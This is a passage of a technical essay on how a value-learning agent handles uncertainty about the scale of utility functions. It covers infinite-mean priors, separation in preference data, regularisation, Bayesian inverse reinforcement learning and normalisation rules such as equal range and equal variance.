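A designer who wants to leave the utility functions unchanged can restrict the agent to priors with finite means, such as a gamma or lognormal prior, or one with a maximum. The agent can then maximise expected utility as usual, but the result may depend heavily on a part of the prior for which the designer has no evidence. If the designer cuts off Broome's prior at 1,024 and rescales it, the mean is about 23, whereas a cut-off of 2²⁰ (about a million) gives a mean of about 420. Raising the cut-off hardly changes the probabilities below 1,024, yet it gives the hypothesis about 18 times as much influence relative to a rival whose scale is fixed. Norton suggests ignoring outcomes so improbable that we feel sure they won't happen, but this has the same difficulty because someone has to choose the probability threshold.

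A rule that allows only finite means also faces an objection of principle, because an agent could have good reason to hold a prior with an infinite mean. Someone could toss a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time, count the tails before the first head, and set the scale to 2 to that power. An agent that knew this would be right to hold Broome's prior, and telling it to hold another would mean telling it to ignore the evidence. For money, one can reply that nobody has unlimited funds to put in an envelope, but utility has no such obvious limit. The rule is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a designer whose prior is partly guesswork, but it doesn't show what an agent with good reason for an infinite mean should do. Broome thought in 1995 that nobody had yet solved the paradox satisfactorily.

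Using medians avoids infinite means and the dependence on extreme scales. Broome's prior has a median of 2 and the half-Cauchy a median of 1. The median of 1/s is also the reciprocal of the median of s, so the result doesn't depend on whether the designer writes a ratio or its reciprocal. An even number of equally likely values can have a range of medians, and the designer then has to choose one in a way that preserves this property. In the lognormal example, both hypotheses have a median scale of 1, so they would get equal weight instead of being weighted 7 to 93.

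The median doesn't reflect how much is at stake, however. A gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.6 and gains 10 with probability 0.4 has a median result of a loss of 1, so an agent that chooses by medians refuses it. Two independent gambles of this kind lose overall only if both lose, which has a probability of 0.36. The median result of the pair is a gain of 9, so the agent accepts the pair even though it would refuse either gamble offered alone.

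Averaging the logarithm of the scale is a compromise, because large scales have some influence on the result but much less than they have on the mean. Converting the average back gives the geometric mean, which is 4 for Broome's prior. If one option is equally likely to be worth twice or half as much as the other, the average logarithm of the ratio is zero, so the agent has no reason to swap. Under a proper prior, an agent that ranks options by their average logarithm can't want to swap at every value in the doubling problem. Doubling would have to be more likely than halving at every value, so the prior's weights would have to rise forever and couldn't sum to one.

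Even this protection depends on the ratio between the options being fixed. Suppose one option is worth the square of the other, and the smaller value is 2 to the power 2ⁿ with Broome's probabilities. The base-2 logarithms of the values are then 1, 2, 4, 8, …, and the original paradox returns. An agent that holds 16, with a logarithm of 4, expects the other option's logarithm to be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so it prefers to swap. Using logarithms also requires a utility scale with a true zero, because adding a constant to every utility can reverse a choice based on expected logarithms, but not one based on expected utility. An option with any chance of being worth exactly zero has an expected logarithm of minus infinity.

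A designer can avoid the problem with zero by applying medians or logarithms only to the scales, which are always positive, and then maximising expected utility with the result. But the answer depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose two candidates each have a probability of one half. The first has a scale of 1, and the second has a scale of 0.9 with probability 0.6 or 100 with probability 0.4. The table shows the first candidate's loudness when the designer treats the second as one hypothesis with an uncertain scale, and when the designer splits it into two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2.

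| Summary of each scale | Second candidate as one hypothesis | Second candidate as two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 53% | 2.4% |
| Geometric mean | 14% | 2.4% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The agent's beliefs are the same in both columns. Only the mean gives the same loudness no matter how the designer arranges the list. But under Broome's prior and the half-Cauchy, the mean is infinite, while the median and geometric mean are finite.

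## Checking whether observed choices remove the paradox

A prior with an infinite mean can make an agent want to swap no matter what value it learns. But a value-learning agent usually sees some of people's choices before it acts, so it uses its posterior instead. If the choices give the scale a finite posterior mean, the agent can't want to swap at every value. Whether the posterior mean is finite depends mainly on whether people ever chose the option that the agent's hypothesis ranks lower.

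### One gap of unknown size

Set choice precision to 1, and suppose that one option is better than another by an unknown amount s. A person then chooses the better option with probability σ(s) and the worse one with probability σ(−s). If she makes a choices for the better option and b choices for the worse one, the likelihood (the probability of her choices given s) is

σ(s)^a × σ(−s)^b.

The posterior density is proportional to this likelihood times the prior density f(s).

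When every choice agrees, b is zero and the likelihood is σ(s)^a. It rises towards 1 as s grows, so the data never count against a very large scale. It is also at least (½)^a at every s, so the posterior mean is at least (½)^a times the prior mean. An infinite prior mean, such as the half-Cauchy's, therefore stays infinite after any number of agreeing choices. If s²f(s) always increases with s, an agent wants to swap at every value. It still wants to after agreeing choices, because σ(s)^a also increases with s, and so the product of the two does too.

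A single contrary choice makes the posterior mean of s finite under any proper prior. It multiplies the likelihood by σ(−s) = 1/(1 + e^s), which is less than e^(−s), and s × e^(−s) is never more than 1/e, so its average under the prior is finite. Each further contrary choice multiplies the likelihood by another factor that falls exponentially in s.

The table shows the mean of a half-Cauchy prior before and after ten choices, with and without a cut-off on the scale.

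| Largest scale allowed | No choices | All ten agree | Nine agree, one is contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 20 | 1.8 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite | 1.8 |

Ten agreeing choices make the cut-off matter more, because they rule out small scales but not large ones. With one contrary choice, the cut-off hardly matters. If s is also the smaller amount in the doubling problem, the agent then swaps when it holds less than about 3.3 and keeps any larger amount.

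The improper 1/s prior has a different problem at small scales. When s is close to zero, the person chooses almost at random between the two options, so any sequence of N choices has probability of about (½)^N. The posterior density near zero is therefore about (½)^N/s, and its integral down to zero is infinite. No data can make this posterior proper, since even a contrary choice only makes the integral converge at large s.

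This failure is easy to miss in practice. With nine agreeing choices and one contrary one, ruling out scales below 10⁻⁶ gives a posterior mean of about 1.7. The designer would have to lower the limit to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to bring the mean down to 0.4. With ninety agreeing choices and ten contrary ones, the posterior is still improper, but the weight near zero is so small that a numerical calculation would probably never detect it.

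### When contrary choices don't help

These results assume that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the gap grows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an alternative in which annotators err with the same probability on every question. Suppose they answer at random 10 per cent of the time. They then choose the worse option at least 5 per cent of the time, however large the gap is. As s grows, the likelihood of nine agreeing choices and one contrary one approaches 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.03, instead of zero. With a half-Cauchy prior, the mean of s therefore remains infinite after these observations, and more contrary choices would not change that.

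The same thing happens if the agent gives any probability to the hypothesis that the person guesses every time, because guessing can produce any choices at any scale. More generally, choices constrain only the product of precision and scale, so an agent that is unsure of the precision learns less about the scale from each mistake. A designer who adds an error rate, even if only to stop a few careless labels from distorting the rewards, should use a prior whose mean is already finite.

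### Several features

Reward models have many parameters, so one contrary choice does not always remove the paradox. Suppose that the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and length, with weights w. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The likelihood is the product of σ(w · dᵢ) over all comparisons, where w · dᵢ is the predicted reward gap in favour of the chosen response.

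The table gives four comparisons and the predicted gaps when accuracy has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.7.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In comparison 3 the annotator chose the less accurate response, but these weights explain the choice because that response was also much longer. Doubling the weights makes each of the first three choices more probable, so they put no upper limit on the scale. Comparison 4 does limit the scale, because its choice fits only if the weight on accuracy is zero or negative. Comparisons 1 and 2 require that weight to be at least the absolute value of the weight on length. Only weights of zero satisfy all of these conditions.

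In general, the posterior mean is finite under any proper prior if no nonzero weight vector w explains every choice, that is, if none makes w · dᵢ zero or positive in every comparison. To see why, write w as a scale s times a direction u of length 1. In every direction, at least one choice has a negative u · dᵢ. Take the size of the most negative u · dᵢ in each direction, and let m be the smallest of these sizes over all directions. Since the directions form a closed and bounded set, m is above zero. The likelihood at scale s is at most e^(−ms), which falls fast enough to make the mean finite, as it did with one gap.

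Statisticians call the data separated when such a weight vector exists. In *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) studied how separation affects logistic regression, which has the same likelihood as the model above. They were responding to Andrew Gelman and colleagues, who had recommended Cauchy priors as a default and reported the posterior mode (the most probable value). The mode can look reasonable even when the posterior mean is infinite. In the example with ten agreeing choices and a half-Cauchy prior, the mode is about 2.6.

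Ghosh and colleagues call separation complete when some weight vector gets every observation strictly right. They proved that under a multivariate Cauchy prior, which treats all directions alike, every posterior mean exists if there is no separation and none exists if separation is complete. If each weight has its own independent Cauchy prior, the posterior mean of a weight fails to exist exactly when its feature separates the data by itself. In a preference dataset, length would be such a feature if annotators never chose the shorter response. The results for the two priors differ because independent Cauchy priors make it very unlikely that several weights are huge at once.

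In ordinary logistic regression, subtracting a feature's average can stop the feature from separating the data by itself, because the model's constant term absorbs the shift. This doesn't work for comparisons, because subtracting the average length from both responses leaves the difference in their lengths unchanged.

Ghosh and colleagues also simulated 30 observations in which one predictor separated the data, and drew a million samples from the posterior under each of three priors. With a Cauchy prior, the running average of that predictor's weight diverged. It settled quickly with a normal prior and with a t prior with seven degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal but a finite mean. In a second dataset, no single predictor separated the data, so the posterior means existed under independent Cauchy priors, but the running averages still converged slowly. They concluded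 that normal priors gave the most reasonable scales and predicted about as well as the other priors.

If the prior has a finite mean, the posterior mean is also finite, because the likelihood of the observed choices is never above 1.

### Small and very consistent preference sets

Separation is certain when the vectors dᵢ are linearly independent, as they normally are when there are no more comparisons than features. Some w then solves all the equations w · dᵢ = 1, and so explains every choice, whatever the annotators chose. If the annotators chose at random, the chance of separation would still be exactly one half with twice as many comparisons as features, provided that the features have no special alignment. A reward model with 4,000 features in its final layer could therefore fit 4,000 comparisons perfectly, and would have an even chance of fitting 8,000 random ones.

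That calculation holds the features fixed, but engineers often train them too, which gives the model even more freedom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical theory doesn't carry over directly to neural reward models, because one network has to score every prompt and response. A reviewer can still look for training comparisons that the model gets wrong. If there are none, the comparisons set no upper limit on the scale.

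Repeating a question helps only to a limited extent. If annotators disagree about a pair of responses, any direction that explains both answers must give the two responses equal reward, but it can still create enormous reward gaps between the responses in other pairs.

Separation takes a simpler form when each item has its own score instead of a set of features. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the estimated utility of an item that beats every opponent diverges to infinity. Finite estimates exist if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) attributes this condition to Ford (1957) and gives the example of a player who has won all five games against another. The infinite estimate describes the likelihood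 correctly but is a poor prediction.

Some ways of preparing data deliberately remove contrary choices. A majority vote reduces a nine-to-one vote to a single label, and filtering out close comparisons has a similar effect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a method that generates several responses, scores them and pairs the best with another. The lower-scoring response can never win, so the training loss for a pair depends only on ln σ(reward gap), and a larger gap always lowers the loss. Such data may be excellent for learning which response is better, but not for learning how much better it is.

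### Regularisation as a prior on scale

Engineers usually keep rewards finite with regularisation, a penalty on large values. Ridge regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. Maximising ln σ(s) for n agreeing choices minus s²/(2v) gives the mode of the posterior under a normal prior with mean zero and variance v. At this mode,

s = n × v × σ(−s).

With five agreeing choices, the estimated gap is 1.2 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 4.7 if it is 10 and 8.7 if it is 100. The choices are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the penalty. The estimate depends only on the product of the number of choices, n, and the prior's variance, v, so 500 agreeing choices with a standard deviation of 1 also give 4.7. An engineer who collects more unanimous votes without changing the penalty will get a larger estimated reward gap.

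*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses a ridge penalty because its sets of comparisons always allow a perfect ordering, so the utilities have no finite estimate without a penalty. The penalty corresponds to a normal prior with variance C. The paper sets C to 1 because performance got worse below 1 and levelled off at 1 and above. This is a good reason if the scores are used only to measure consistency, but it is not evidence about scale, because the utilities of a perfectly ordered set keep growing as C rises.

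Other penalties imply other priors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to the designer's existing reward function, and derives a squared penalty from a normal prior centred on that function. In practice it replaces the penalty with tanh, which keeps the correction within fixed limits and so rules out large corrections that the normal prior would only make improbable.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) puts a Beta prior on the probability of preferring one response, for example a uniform one, and penalises estimates that stray from it. A uniform prior on the probability is also a prior on the reward gap, with tails that fall exponentially. After n unanimous choices, the exact posterior mean of the gap is

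1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is 2.3 for five choices and 5.2 for a hundred. This prior expresses a fairly strong opinion about scale, although "uniform" makes it sound neutral.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. For example, an observer might watch an expert walk through a building and infer where she wants to go. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposes treating the expert's actions as evidence for updating a prior over reward functions. In one small example from the paper, high reward at any of three places would explain the same behaviour, so giving a single reward function would hide most of the uncertainty.

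The method works as follows. The observer knows how actions lead from one state to another, and how much the expert discounts later rewards. For each candidate reward function R, the observer calculates Q(s, a), the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The model then assumes that

P(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b)),

where b runs over the available actions and β is choice precision. Multiplying these probabilities for all observed actions gives the likelihood. A computer usually draws samples from the posterior because it can't calculate it directly.

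With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to Q. Doubling every reward doubles every Q, so the earlier results apply here too. If the expert always takes the uniquely best action under some reward function, multiplying that function by ever larger numbers keeps making her behaviour more probable. As with a unanimous vote, only the prior then keeps the scale finite.

Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different problems. An observer with no information can use a uniform prior within fixed bounds. A normal or Laplace prior suits problems where most states have little reward, and a Beta prior suits planning problems where a few goal states have high reward and the rest low. They also considered an improper prior that gives every reward function the same density.

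| Prior for the reward of each of n states | Implied scale | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −R to R | Largest reward usually close to R in size when n is large | Finite |
| Flat and improper | No limit | Does not exist |
| Normal with standard deviation σ | Length of the reward vector near σ√n | Finite |
| Laplace with mean absolute reward b | Length near b√(2n) when n is large | Finite |
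| Beta with peaks at 0 and R | Range usually close to R when n is large | Finite |
| Weights normalised to sum to 1 in absolute value | Fixed by declaration | Finite |

The flat prior fails whatever the expert does. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes every Q-value by the same amount, so the predicted actions stay the same. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the constant, and the prior's infinite total weight remains infinite after the expert's choices are observed.

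Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the normalisation in the last row when bounding how much worse a robot's policy is than the best one under the expert's unknown reward function. Multiplying the reward function by a positive number can make this loss arbitrarily large or small, so they required the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. They used a uniform prior and left the effect of other priors to future work.

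Their constraint makes the bound meaningful, but it also sets the unit of utility. Suppose a traveller gives equal weight to each minute saved and each point of comfort, so the normalised weights are ½ and ½. If the designer measures time in hours instead, the raw weights become 60 and 1, and the normalised weights become 60/61 and 1/61. The preferences haven't changed, but every difference in utility is now about 30 times smaller.

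### How a vague prior fixes the scale

A uniform prior over many rewards says a great deal about their overall scale. Take a ball of radius 1 in 20 dimensions, with one dimension for each weight. The volume within radius r is proportional to r²⁰, so the share of the prior in the outer tenth of the radius is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

In one dimension, the share of the prior beyond a radius of 0.9 would be 10 per cent. With 20 weights, half of the prior lies beyond a radius of 0.966. Similarly, if 20 independent rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one exceeds 0.9 in absolute value is also 88 per cent. Even if a designer calls this prior agnostic, it makes the agent almost certain that the scale is near the maximum.

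Normal priors do something similar. If 20 weights are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there is a 95 per cent probability that the length of the weight vector lies between 3.1 and 5.8. Few designers would claim to know the scale that accurately.

The number of features can also make one hypothesis louder than another. Suppose one candidate utility function depends on a single feature and another on 20. Each feature can be present or absent in any combination, and every weight has a standard normal prior. The range of a function is the sum of its weights' absolute values, which averages 0.8 for the first candidate and 16 for the second. If the two are equally probable, the candidate with more features has a loudness of 20/21, or 95 per cent. To avoid this, the designer can write the weights as a scale times a direction and give each its own prior.

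*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates them in this way when learning the preferences of individual users. The weights on the rewards are positive and sum to 1, with a symmetric Dirichlet prior that treats them all alike before any data arrive. A separate temperature τ, the reciprocal of choice precision, has a lognormal prior with a median of 2 and a spread of 1. The log-odds of a choice are the weighted difference in rewards divided by τ. The method samples the weights and τ together, then averages over τ to get a posterior for the weights. A user who answers very consistently gets a low temperature, while her weights still sum to 1. This is enough to find her priorities among the rewards, but comparing how much two users care would require a further assumption.

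Limiting the size of rewards can also limit how reliable the model allows an expert to be. Ramachandran and Amir proved that their sampling algorithm runs quickly if the maximum reward is inversely proportional to the number of states. They said this was not really a restriction, because the mean reward can be multiplied by a constant afterwards without changing the best policy, but by then the inference has already used the small rewards. With 1,000 states, a maximum reward of 0.001, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the gap in Q between two actions can't exceed 0.018, so the model predicts that an expert chooses the better of two actions at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Raising β by a factor of 1,000 would allow for a reliable expert, but it would also undo the restriction their proof relies on.

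### Acting on the posterior mean

Once the agent has a posterior, it has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward function has the lowest expected loss. The argument is short. A policy π visits each state s some expected number of times, counting later visits for less. Call this number d(s). The policy's value under R is Σ d(s) × R(s), so its average over the posterior is

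E[Σ d(s) × R(s)] = Σ d(s) × E[R(s)].

A policy's expected value over the posterior on reward functions equals its value under the mean reward function. A risk-neutral agent that won't learn anything more can therefore discard everything in its posterior except the mean.

The result is convenient, but it means that a few samples with large numbers can determine what the agent does. Suppose the booking assistant draws 100 utility functions from its posterior. In 90 of them the train is better than the bus by 1, and in the other 10 the bus is better by 20. The train's mean advantage is (90 × 1 − 10 × 20)/100 = −1.1, so the assistant books the bus, even though it assigns a 90 per cent probability to the train being better. As with the wide lognormal prior, this is the right decision only if the large numbers reflect a justified belief about how much is at stake.

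Observed choices quickly rule out large-scale samples that predict them badly, so the samples that survive tend to agree with the data. The danger is in decisions the data don't cover. If none of the comparisons tests safety, the posterior for the weight on safety may be the same as the prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero with a finite mean, the average weight is zero, and a risk-neutral agent ignores safety however uncertain the weight is. An agent that plans for bad cases would behave differently. If the prior is slightly lopsided and very wide, safety could outweigh everything the agent has learned.

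Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report another objection to the posterior mean, which is that its best policy can be inconsistent with the expert's behaviour because it averages in many reward functions that don't fit that behaviour. They describe the posterior mode as a possible improvement. The objection is fair if the aim is to find one reward function that explains the demonstrations. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns expected loss under the whole posterior, including the possibility that the expert made mistakes.

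The posterior mode depends on how the designer parameterizes the scale. With nine agreeing choices, one contrary choice and a half-Cauchy prior, the mode is about 1.4 if the designer works with s, and about 1.9 if the designer works with ln s and converts the answer back. The posterior mean of s is 1.8 in both cases, as long as the designer averages s rather than ln s.

### Temperature, priors and posterior quality

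Researchers who use these methods have to choose a precision or temperature, and its effect on the results depends on what they measure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits reward functions to the actions of language models before and after they reason. On held-out states, the fitted models predict 29.2 per cent of the actions taken without reasoning and 45.2 per cent of those taken after it. The paper repeats the analysis at several values of β. The size of the learned values changes, but the gap between beliefs and actions is smaller after reasoning at every setting. Anyone comparing the fitted values with values from another model would still need to justify the choice of β.

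Errors in β do more harm when the reward scale can't adjust to compensate. Suppose the true reward gap and the true precision are both 1, so the odds of someone choosing the worse option are about 1 to 2.7. An agent that keeps the gap at 1 but assumes a precision of 10 calculates odds of about 1 to 22,000. After seeing an ordinary mistake, it will prefer almost any other reward function that makes the choice look sensible. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating precision is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that inferring precision from data helps to avoid this. The finding also held for several kinds of systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for questions where bias is likely to distort people's judgement.

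High precision can also overwhelm the prior. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer rewards that depend on what happened earlier, such as a reward for delivering coffee only after collecting it. They found that if β is too low, reward functions that fit the data less well can look more plausible than the true one. If β is too high, small differences in fit produce such extreme likelihood ratios that the prior makes no difference. They set β to 50 and raised the likelihood, but not the prior, to the power 1/T, which is equivalent to counting each observation as 1/T of an observation. The smallest T was between 50 and 300, depending on the task.

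They tested the method in three simulated grids, averaging the reward over 100 episodes.

| Task | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge while avoiding hazards | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could beat the expert because the expert acted with noise and the agent optimised fully. The results show that the method recovers useful goals. The experiment didn't test whether the method can learn scale, because Topper and colleagues gave it the set of possible reward values in advance.

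Scale matters more when an agent has to combine a learned reward with one that nobody demonstrated. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent facing two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and the other with a tiger (−100). The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the door with the gold. The agent doesn't know, but can listen first for a penalty of 1. Since the expert never listens, the agent can't infer the size of this penalty from her behaviour.

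Assume that listening always reveals where the tiger is and that the discount factor is 0.9. If the inference multiplies the learned rewards for gold and the tiger by k and leaves the cost of listening at 1, listening is worth 9k − 1 and opening a door at random is worth −40.5k. The agent listens only if k is above about 0.02. An agent that has learned the right preferences between gold and the tiger at one hundredth of the right scale will therefore open a door at random.

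Vuorio and colleagues note that the assumed temperature affects this scale. If the expert is assumed to make almost no mistakes, tiny differences in reward can explain her choices, and the normal prior keeps the inferred differences as small as those choices allow. If she is assumed to be very noisy, explaining her choices requires large differences. They therefore rescale the learned rewards to a fixed range and state the cost of exploration relative to the maximum reward. The agent's decision to listen then depends on a number that the designer chose explicitly.

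The way the posterior is computed can also hide problems with scale. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the method practical for large problems by fitting a normal distribution to the posterior for each reward, starting from a prior with mean zero and variance 1. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead sample Q and calculate the reward from each sample, which takes much less computation than calculating Q from rewards. They report that their method captures the posterior and imitates experts better than Chan and van der Schaar's. With a prior whose mean is finite, either method can give a usable estimate of scale. With a half-Cauchy prior and a flawless expert, a fitted normal distribution would still have a finite mean, because every normal distribution does.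 A sampler's averages would at least keep jumping as it found larger values, as Ghosh and colleagues saw in their simulation.

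## Choosing a normalisation rule when hypotheses share no unit

If a designer has no common unit for the candidate utility functions, a normalisation rule can calculate their relative scale from the functions themselves. It measures how widely each function's values are spread over a set of options, then rescales the functions so that the spreads are equal. Neither a prior over scale nor more data about choices will determine the relative scale in this case.

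Each option xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, the weights sum to one, and ū is the weighted average of a function u over the options. The main rules divide u by one of these quantities.

| Rule | Divide u by |
|---|---|
| Equal range | max u − min u |
| Equal mean-to-maximum | max u − ū |
| Equal variance | √(Σᵢ wᵢ × (u(xᵢ) − ū)²), the standard deviation |

The agent then weights each rescaled function by its probability, adds them up, and chooses the option with the highest total. A function that gives every option the same value has a spread of zero, and the designer can leave it out because it can't affect the choice.

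### The case for each rule

Economists call equal range the zero-one rule, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral theories in 2000. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that it has the best formal properties of the rules he studied, though he had expected little of it. It treats a function and its negative alike, and duplicating an option doesn't change the normalisation.

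Armstrong's later post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the rules in terms of how much utility you would give up elsewhere to control your own decisions. If a nemesis is about to make all your decisions and will choose whatever is worst for you, the most you would give up to take over is the range. If a random process is about to decide instead, it is the distance from the mean to the maximum. Each rule makes the corresponding amount equal for every candidate function. Variance doesn't fit this interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

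Armstrong found mean-to-maximum the most appealing rule. He saw an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best, and he doubted that the worst outcome should matter. He also worried that a rule based on the worst outcome would expose the agent to extortion.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject both rules in favour of equal variance. They object that mean-to-maximum treats a function differently if it is turned upside down. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted options are worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The mean is 0.99, so the distance to the maximum is 0.01. If 99 options are worth 0 and one is worth 1, the distance is 0.99. The rule therefore makes the gap between good and bad options 99 times as large in the first case as in the second.

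One objection to equal range uses the example of Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Equal range makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as a fall from the best outcome to the worst is under the utilitarian one. Her family's lives are a minute fraction of that difference, so she must tell the truth, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001 per cent. Equal variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence because that theory's options cluster at the two ends of its range, which makes its standard deviation large relative to its range, while most of the utilitarian theory's options lie close together.

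MacAskill and colleagues want theories with equal probability to have equal say in decisions, and they give two arguments that variance achieves this. One is geometric. With two options, a theory is a point on a graph whose coordinates are the options' values, and the theories that are indifferent between the options form a diagonal line. A theory on this line has no say, so its distance from the line can serve as a measure of its say. The points (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) are 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1 away from it. Their standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are smaller by a factor of √2 in each case. (The paper's proof says the distance equals the standard deviation, but with n options it is √n times as large. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the factor is the same for every theory.)

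This argument assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure. If distance is instead the largest absolute change in any one option's value, the same reasoning leads to a rule that equalises the range. If it is the sum of the absolute changes across options, the reasoning leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from the median.

The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose you add a tiny amount of probability to a theory without knowing the utilities that other theories assign. This changes the choice between two options only if they were almost tied, and the chance of a change is proportional to the gap between the options under the theory. If the choice does change, the new choice is better under the theory by the same gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over pairs of options is twice the variance, so equalising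 the expected gain across theories means equalising their variances. If you equalise only the chance of changing the decision, you equalise the average absolute gap instead.

MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection to equal say that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. They disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it matters if the aim is to stop improbable theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision, or to make some principled choice when no real comparison exists. A designer who adopts one of these rules therefore decides how much influence each utility function gets without learning how much is at stake under it.

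### An option that nobody chooses

In the earlier three-option example, the utility function u₁ gives A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 0.7, u₂ gives them 1, 0 and 0.7, and each function has a probability of one half. The two functions have the same range, the same distance from mean to maximum and the same variance, so all three rules leave their relative scale unchanged, and the compromise, C, has the highest expected utility.

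Adding an option D that is worth −9 under u₁ and 0.5 under u₂ raises the range of u₁ from 1 to 10 and leaves the range of u₂ at 1. The table shows each rescaled function shifted so that its lowest value is 0.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ rescaled | u₂ rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.835 |
| D | −9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

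Equal range now selects A. D is worse than both A and C under each function, so an agent certain of either function would not choose it. But adding D has shrunk the normalised gaps between A, B and C under u₁ to a tenth of their former size. A less extreme D would also have changed the choice, because equal range selects A whenever D is worth less than −4/3 under u₁.

Under the other two rules, the result depends on the weight the designer gives to D. The agent chooses C when the scale of u₂ relative to u₁ is between 3/7 and 7/3, and A when it is higher. The table gives this relative scale, with A, B and C sharing the remaining weight equally.

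| Weight on D | Equal range | Equal mean-to-maximum | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 (choose A) | 6.3 (choose A) | 11.4 (choose A) |
| 1% | 10 (choose A) | 1.2 (choose C) | 2.5 (choose A) |
| 0.1% | 10 (choose A) | 1.02 (choose C) | 1.2 (choose C) |

Equal range does not use the weights, so a very unlikely option can determine the scale. The other rules can give such an option less weight, but someone has to decide how unlikely it is. Variance is more sensitive than mean-to-maximum to a rare extreme value because it squares the deviation.

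If every option counts equally, the result depends on how finely the designer divides the options, so the designer still has to make the decision. If the list contains A, C and three copies of B, equal mean-to-maximum selects B. Equal range and equal variance still select C, although the copies change the scales under equal variance.

Armstrong's main worry about variance was related. He applied the rules to whole policies, which say what to do in each possible situation. Suppose an agent will see whether a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer before it acts, and no candidate function cares about the star. Its policies now include a separate choice for each colour. If the agent weights all policies equally, each function averages over two independent choices, which halves the variance of any function whose stakes lie in that situation. The rule then scales that function up by √2 relative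 to one whose stakes lie elsewhere. Equal range and equal mean-to-maximum don't have this problem. A designer can also avoid it by calculating the variance within each situation and averaging over situations, because splitting a situation into two identical halves leaves that average unchanged.

### One decision or all decisions

MacAskill and colleagues recommend an average of this kind. They call a rule narrow if it rescales the functions afresh for each decision, and broad if it rescales them once for all decisions the agent might face. A broad rule allows a decision to matter more under one theory than another. For example, whether to lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian.

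They also show that every narrow rule of this kind can make an agent choose in circles. Suppose one theory has probability 0.4 and ranks C above B above A, and two others have probability 0.3 each, one ranking A above C above B and the other B above A above C. When there are only two options, a narrow rule gives every theory the same gap between them, so the agent chooses the option preferred by theories with more total probability. It therefore exchanges A for B, B for C, and C for A. This is similar to the swap paradox, and both occur because the unit changes from one comparison to the next.

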